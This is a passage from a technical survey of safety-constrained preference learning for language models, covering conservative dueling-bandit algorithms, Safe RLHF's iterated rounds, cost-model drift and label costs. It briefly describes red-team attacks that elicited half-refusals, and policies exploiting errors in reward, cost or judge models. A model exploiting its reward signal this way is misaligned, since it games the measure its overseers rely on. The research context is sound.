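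The learner fails even though it receives the exact rewards of the baseline responses, because the test adds those rewards to the running total but doesn't use them to narrow the confidence set. Deb and colleagues point out that a modified test that measures how much each pair gains or loses relative to the baseline would work here. Their result rules out using the old test unchanged, but not every method based on total reward.

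A second problem arises when the test fails and the learner falls back on the baseline. A conservative learner with numerical rewards can use the baseline and record the reward. A learner that relies on comparisons would have to show the baseline response twice, and the resulting preference would be random and carry no information. The learner therefore stops learning while it still knows too little to explore safely.

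### Pairing the baseline with something uncertain

The constraint counts only the better response in a pair, so any pair that includes the baseline is acceptable. MaxInP-BC, the main algorithm of Deb and colleagues, uses this freedom to keep learning during fallback rounds. Rewards are linear in d features, and each round has five steps:

1. As in the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, drop every response that is certainly worse than another, call the rest promising, and find the two promising responses whose comparison is most uncertain.
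2. Compute c = 2ρu, where u is the uncertainty of that pair and ρ is again the size of the ellipsoid, and cap c at the largest possible gap. No promising response falls short of the best by more than c.
3. Compute 1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α) · score(baseline). This is the least that showing the pair could add to the account, because the best response scores 1/2 and the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds 1/4.
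4. If the account would stay at or above zero, show the pair and update the account by this amount. Otherwise, show the baseline with the promising response that is most uncertain relative to it, and add α · score(baseline).
5. Use the user's choice to update the estimates, whichever pair the user saw.

With α = 5% and a baseline score of 0.38, an empty account allows exploration when c is at most 0.57. A pair with c = 2 needs 19 fallback rounds before it can be explored. c also tends to fall during those rounds, because each adds a new comparison.

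The fallback comparisons are informative enough because the baseline can't be close to both responses if they are far apart in the directions that the data have tested least. By the triangle inequality, the uncertainty of the fallback pair is at least half that of the pair the learner wanted to show. The elliptical potential argument then limits how often the uncertainty can be large, and therefore how often the learner needs to fall back.

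Deb and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the account never goes below zero and the number of fallback rounds has an upper limit that doesn't depend on K. The regret is at most of order

d√K/γ + G·d²/(γ²α²s²),

where γ is the minimum slope of the logistic curve, G is the largest amount by which the baseline can fall short of the best response, and s = σ(−G) is its lowest possible score. The first term is the usual price of learning from comparisons. The second is the price of caution, and it stays fixed as K grows.

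The second term is fixed but can be large. With ten features, a largest reward gap of 5, G = 0.5 and α = 5%, it is about 3 billion, and halving α quadruples it. The same guarantee holds if the algorithm uses only the fact that baseline scores lie between s and one half, rather than their exact values.

### Beyond linear rewards

BTIGW-BC extends the approach to other reward functions. It relies on an online regression method that predicts users' choices almost as well as the best function in some class. To choose responses, it uses inverse gap weighting. With n responses available, a response whose predicted reward is g below the best gets probability

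1/(n + w·g),

and the predicted best response gets the rest. With 40 responses and w = 100, a response 0.5 below the best gets 1.1%, and one 2 below gets 0.4%. The weight w rises as predictions improve. On an ordinary round, the algorithm draws both responses from this distribution. On a fallback round, it pairs the baseline with a single draw.

The learner explores only if its accumulated credits are at least a quarter of an upper bound on its total regret so far. The learner uses this bound, which comes from the regression method's guarantee, because it has no ellipsoid to show that a particular pair is good enough. A fallback round is uninformative if it happens to draw the baseline itself.

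If R(K) bounds the regression method's total excess prediction loss, the regret is at most of order

√(nK·Q) + G·n·Q/(α²s²), with Q = R(K)/γ + 1/γ².

For a finite class of reward functions, R(K) doesn't grow with K, so the loss due to caution is again fixed. The guarantee requires the true reward function to be in the class.

### What the simulations found

Deb and colleagues compared each algorithm with its unconstrained counterpart over 10,000 rounds, on 50 random problems for each setting. The linear problems had 50 responses per round and ten features. The general problems had 40 responses, five features and 64 possible reward functions. Only 14% of responses in the linear problems and 10% in the general ones were better than the baseline.

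| | Linear rewards | General rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the baseline's total score required | 95% | 98% |
| Lowest share kept without the constraint | 84% | 86% |
| Rounds below the required share without the constraint | About 100 | About 190 |
| Lowest share kept with the constraint | 99% | 101% |
| Regret with the constraint, relative to regret without it | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret of always choosing the baseline, relative to regret with the constraint | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

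The unconstrained learners broke the requirement only in the first 1% or 2% of rounds, when they had the least data and, in a live service, would be serving the first users. The constraint reduced performance most when α was small or there were many responses. When the constraint was loose, BTIGW-BC performed as well as its unconstrained counterpart or better.

These results are weaker evidence for the theorems than they may seem. The shares are averages over the 50 problems, so they could hide a run that broke the constraint. Deb and colleagues also multiplied the theoretical width of the ellipsoid by 0.05 for MaxInP-BC, after searching for settings that gave low regret without violations. A developer with live users couldn't run such a search safely, because it involves trying settings that fail. The simulated users followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the experiments didn't include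 a language model.

### Does the constraint limit harm?

A recommendation service loses little when one of two suggestions is poor, because the user can ignore it. But a user who sees dangerous instructions next to a polite refusal has still seen the instructions. Under the constraint of Deb and colleagues, that pair scores at least as high as the refusal alone, however bad the other response is. MaxInP-BC requires the other response to be promising, but early in training almost any response may qualify.

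The constraint also doesn't include a separate cost. In the two-response example, an algorithm that learns only from helpfulness eventually shows A twice, with a perfect score of one half and an average cost of 0.7. A trusted baseline that always gives B doesn't prevent this, because the constraint requires only that users get a response nearly as good as B or better.

A developer could ask users which response is less harmful and apply the constraint to those answers. The constraint would guarantee that the less harmful response in each pair is usually acceptable, but leave the other unrestricted. Constraining the more harmful response instead would protect users from both. However, pairing the baseline with an uncertain response would then no longer be safe, and the only certain fallback would be to show the baseline twice, from which the developer would learn nothing.

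A limit on average cost lets the learner sometimes show a response that may be unsafe, provided the baseline has some slack. Suppose the baseline always gives B, which has a slack of 0.3, and C's cost may be as high as 5. A pair of B and C then has an average cost of at most 2.35. If the learner shows that pair 11% of the time and B twice otherwise, the expected cost of every round is at most 0, and about one comparison in nine is informative. The calculation needs harm labels or another way to fix the zero point, because slack is an absolute quantity. The limit also protects users only on average, and those who see C receive the full harm.

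No theorem in these papers shows that a learner can infer both helpfulness and harm from human judgements, keep the expected cost within the limit in every round, and still have regret that grows more slowly than K. Kitamura and colleagues prove safety in every episode under a separate cost limit, but their learner doesn't have to infer rewards and costs from human choices. Deb and colleagues' learner does learn from human choices, but without a separate cost. They leave open a version in which every pair must meet the baseline's standard, and an extension to policies whose actions affect what happens next.

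## Repeated rounds of safety training in practice

No theorem covers the whole problem, but developers have put language models through repeated rounds of safety training for several years. The best-documented case is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues ran for three rounds in 2023. Over those rounds, the share of harmful responses from their model, Alpaca-7B, fell from 53% to 2.45% on their evaluation prompts.

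### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Each round had four steps:

1. The latest model wrote three to six different responses to each prompt.
2. Crowdworkers marked every response as safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The team trained a new reward model and a new cost model, each with 7 billion parameters.
4. The PPO algorithm trained the policy against these two models while the multiplier λ adjusted to the average cost.

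Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that had made it misbehave. The second-round model, for example, would explain the advantages of restricting access to education if told to, but the third-round model refused.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from the researchers' attacks | 0 | 464 | 636 |
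| Pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Pairs with two safe responses | 41% | 62% | 83% |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Safety labels that the cost model predicts correctly | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. If the third-round test data had the same mix of safe and unsafe responses as the third-round pairs, a model that labeled every response safe would have been right about 89% of the time.

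The cost model needed the safety labels. When trained on the first round's harmlessness comparisons alone, it classified only 55.4% of responses correctly, barely better than guessing. Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately also helped. When Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference instead, annotators agreed less often (62% of the time, against 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety), and the resulting model improved much less on harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) likewise reports better results on both counts from separate judgements than from a single one.

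The multiplier followed a different rule from the additive one described earlier:

λ_{k+1} = λ_k · exp(α · λ_k · ĉ_k),

where ĉ_k is a moving average of the cost model's scores, measured from the limit. The step size α was 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 in the others. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 1 above the limit, an update raises λ by 4% if λ is 1 and by 8% if it is 2. Under this rule λ can never reach 0, so harm always carries some price.

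Dai and colleagues also split the KL penalty between the two scores and divided the whole objective by 1 + λ. In the notation used here, this makes β proportional to 1 + λ, so increasing λ, the weight on harm, also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. But the reference policy in each round was the previous round's model, so the penalty didn't keep the final model close to Alpaca-7B.

The stricter limit in the later rounds resembles the safety margins of the theoretical methods, except that the researchers chose it by hand. If every response had a cost of −3, annotators would flag about 5% of them. However, the team penalised large scores when training the later cost models but not the first one, so the same score may represent different levels of harm in different rounds.

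In human evaluations, the final model's Elo rating (a scale used in chess) was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

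### How much of this was online

The process was online in that every round used new responses. Within a round, the fixed reward and cost models scored all the responses that PPO generated, and no person judged them.

The team explored passively, sampling responses at several temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choices are) without an exploration bonus or an estimate of uncertainty. The only deliberate exploration was people's search for new prompts.

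No guarantee covered the data collection either. The first batch came from a model with no limit on harm, and the later limits applied to the cost model's average score during training. Chittepu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that even the trained model meets its limit.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates of policy and multiplier to models that handle images as well as text. Companies have not always used a formal limit in safety training. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2 as a case where developers had to set the weights between helpfulness and safety by hand. In the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, Asghari and colleagues collected comparisons far more often than Safe RLHF did, but they had no separate safety score to limit.

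### When the cost model goes out of date

A cost model learns from one policy's responses and then scores another's. Some attacks on Safe RLHF show how this can go wrong. When researchers asked the first-round model about the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer, then discussed suitable weapons anyway. Dai and colleagues describe such half-refusals as an intermediate state that arises when training for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

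Suppose that a cost model can detect only whether a response opens with a refusal. Annotators flag 2% of the old policy's refusals, so the model gives every refusal a cost of log(0.02/0.98), or −3.9. The new policy has learned to open with a refusal and then help, and annotators would flag 30% of its refusals, so a cost model refitted to its responses would give them a cost of −0.8. Under a limit of −3, the old cost model would accept a policy that the refitted one would reject. More labels on the old policy's responses would not correct the error, because −3.9 is already the right cost for those refusals.

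*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model that can't represent the true scores exactly will learn the best approximation for the responses it was trained on. When the policy changes, a different approximation becomes the best one. RLHF with a single round of labels may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data. A more flexible reward model could tell half-refusals from real refusals, but only if the data contained enough of both.

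An outdated model also distorts evaluation. In an earlier Safe RLHF run, *BeaverTails* (2023) used one fixed cost model both to train the policy and to show that its costs had fallen, so some of that fall could come from responses that the model misjudged. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by having people label the final responses. They also compared checkpoints within each round, partly by human evaluation, to stop before the policy began to exploit the models' errors.

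A possible alternative to relabelling is to keep adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) does this, and the policy's true reward then improves faster. This may help the reward model apply what it has already learned to new text, but it can't reveal that annotators would object to something they have never seen.

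### Fresh labels or more labels

Safe RLHF's results don't show how much the fresh responses contributed. By the third round, the project had collected about 95,000 pairs, three times as many as in the first. The prompts, the limit and the starting model had also changed. Dai and colleagues trained cost and reward models on data from all three rounds, but used them only for evaluation. They did not try doing all the training in one round on the pooled data, because they needed the intermediate models to find new attacks.

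*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closer to separating the two effects, though only for reward. The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter model for four rounds. In each round, a much larger reward model stood in for the annotators and compared new pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then fitted a small reward model to the latest comparisons alone, to all the comparisons so far, or to a sample drawn from every round so far, with the total size held constant.

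Using the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, so old judgements remain valuable after the policy has changed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried. Restarting each round from the original model was safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes. Safe RLHF continued from the previous round.

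Pooling old and new data only partly corrects an outdated cost model. In the example above, with equal numbers of old and new refusals, annotators flag 16% of them and the fitted cost is −1.7, still well below the correct −0.8.

Neither project compares equal numbers of safety labels on old and new responses. That comparison would need two sets of labels on the same prompts, one for the starting model's responses and one for the current policy's, with everything else the same.

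### Inferring a limit for robots and cars

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) tests the use of fresh safety labels in simulated control tasks. Its method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), is for problems where the reward is known but the safety cost is not. Annotators judge which of two trajectories is safer and mark each as safe or unsafe.

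The method addresses a problem with averages. In these tasks one accident often leads to others, so a few trajectories have very high costs. A standard Bradley–Terry cost model can rank the trajectories correctly and still underestimate those extremes, which makes the average look too low. PbCRL therefore changes the loss for a trajectory marked unsafe from −log σ(c) to

−log σ(c − δ),

where the "dead zone" δ is 1 at first. This pushes the estimated costs of unsafe trajectories further above the limit of 0.

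The change suits labels that are always correct. With noisy labels it also moves the zero point, because a response that annotators flag half the time gets a cost of δ/2 instead of 0. In the two-response example, annotators flag the harmless response B 43% of the time. Setting δ = 1 would raise B's fitted cost from −0.3 to at least 0.1, so no policy would appear to meet the limit.

A second term in the loss rewards the cost model for spreading out its scores:

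−ζ · (variance of the estimated costs) / (entropy of the preference labels),

where ζ is a small weight. Li, Ruan and Geng say that this encourages exploration, but it isn't an exploration bonus of the kind described earlier, since it doesn't direct the policy towards uncertain behaviour. Its purpose is to give the policy a clearer training signal. The supporting proof shows only that more variance raises an upper bound on the size of that signal, and stretching every score would raise the variance without adding any information. In one navigation task, the term cut the average cost halfway through training from 24.8 to 18.4 and raised the final return (the total reward per episode) from 20.7 to 23.4. A weight ten times as large reduced the final return to 6.5.

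PbCRL makes 18,000 of its 20,000 label queries on an offline dataset before policy training starts, and the other 2,000 on trajectories from the policy during training. In this online stage, it also adjusts δ so that the share of trajectories the cost model classifies as unsafe matches the share that annotators label unsafe.

The table gives the average return and the true cost for three navigation tasks. PPO-BT uses a standard Bradley–Terry cost model, and RLSF is an earlier method that learns whether each step is safe. All three methods that learn the cost had the same number of queries.

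| Task (limit on cost) | Training with the true cost | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5, cost 20.7 | 23.4, cost 18.5 | 24.3, cost 27.0 | 5.8, cost 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8, cost 36.2 | 3.2, cost 34.9 | 4.1, cost 41.9 | 1.1, cost 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0, cost 38.3 | 8.7, cost 37.5 | 9.0, cost 50.8 | −2.0, cost 4.3 |

In the Goal task, PPO-BT's learned cost settled at 0.12, just above its learned limit of 0, while the true cost was 35% over the real limit. PbCRL's average cost was within the real limit in these tasks and in three walking and running tasks. PPO-BT exceeded that limit in all six tasks except Walker2d, where it earned a higher return than PbCRL.

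Without the online stage, PbCRL's cost exceeded the limit in both Goal (22.7) and Push (37.5). A small number of fresh labels may therefore reduce cost considerably, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the offline version also lacked the adjustable dead zone and Li, Ruan and Geng don't state how many labels it used.

The tests were also favourable to the method in other ways, because a program generated the control-task labels from the true costs and the offline trajectories came from an agent trained with those costs. When 30% of the preference labels in Goal were wrong, PbCRL's estimated cost distribution was slightly further from the true one than PPO-BT's. The convergence theorem concerns the learned limit and does not cover harm during training. In a small language-model test on the Safe RLHF data, PbCRL's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe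 RLHF, with little difference in helpfulness.

In a simulator, an agent can have accidents without hurting anyone. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, learn a simulator from past recordings when none exists. A person then drives a car in it for a few minutes, mistakes included. Users compare clips from these drives and say whether safety was the reason for their choice. Preferences given for safety reasons count for more, but they feed into a single reward, with no separate safety limit. The method collects all its comparisons at once, so users don't have to answer a long series of queries. A simulator can't protect annotators from harmful text in the same way, because they have to read the text to judge it.

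### What the labels cost

Each round of Safe RLHF took about two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control, while training took 10 to 20 hours. The annotations cost about $70,000 in total, or roughly 74 cents per pair. A data company tested about 200 candidates and kept 70, paying them an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. The researchers checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% or more of the labels.

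These annotators read a lot of harmful text. In the first round, 51% of the responses were unsafe, compared with 30% in the second and 11% in the third, counting each response once for every pair it appears in. Later rounds were therefore easier on the annotators, even though some of the prompts were deliberate attacks. Dai and colleagues held regular in-person meetings to reduce stress, but they don't report whether the meetings helped.

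The same trend makes safety labels less informative. In the third round, 83% of pairs contained two safe responses, so most harmlessness rankings compared two acceptable responses. Choosing pairs near the safety boundary would give more information for the same money, but it would also show annotators more harmful text.

Some methods need no new labels. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reweights existing comparisons to imitate sampling from the current policy. The method needs about 300 times less computation than online methods but doesn't perform as well.

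### AI judges

An AI judge is cheap and can't be distressed by what it reads. There is fairly good evidence that it can rank models. GPT-4 and the human evaluators both found that Safe RLHF had made the model more helpful and less harmful. But they disagreed about how much, which matters when the constraint is a limit on average harm. GPT-4's ratings imply that the final model beats Alpaca-7B on helpfulness 80% of the time, while the human ratings imply 89%.

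Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 to score harmlessness and told it that a response which was already safe "has to try to bring more helpful information". The harmlessness score therefore partly measured helpfulness, although separate labels were meant to keep the two apart.

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in evaluation because the policy can learn to exploit them, and using the same judge in every round repeats them. Harm that the judge misses also loosens the limit, as it does when human annotators miss it. A developer can measure the miss rate by having people label a random sample of the policy's responses in each round. If 10% of responses are harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 harmful ones, so a miss rate of 20% can be estimated with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If only 2.45% are harmful, as in the final round of Safe RLHF, the sample contains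 about 25 harmful responses and the standard error doubles to 8 points.
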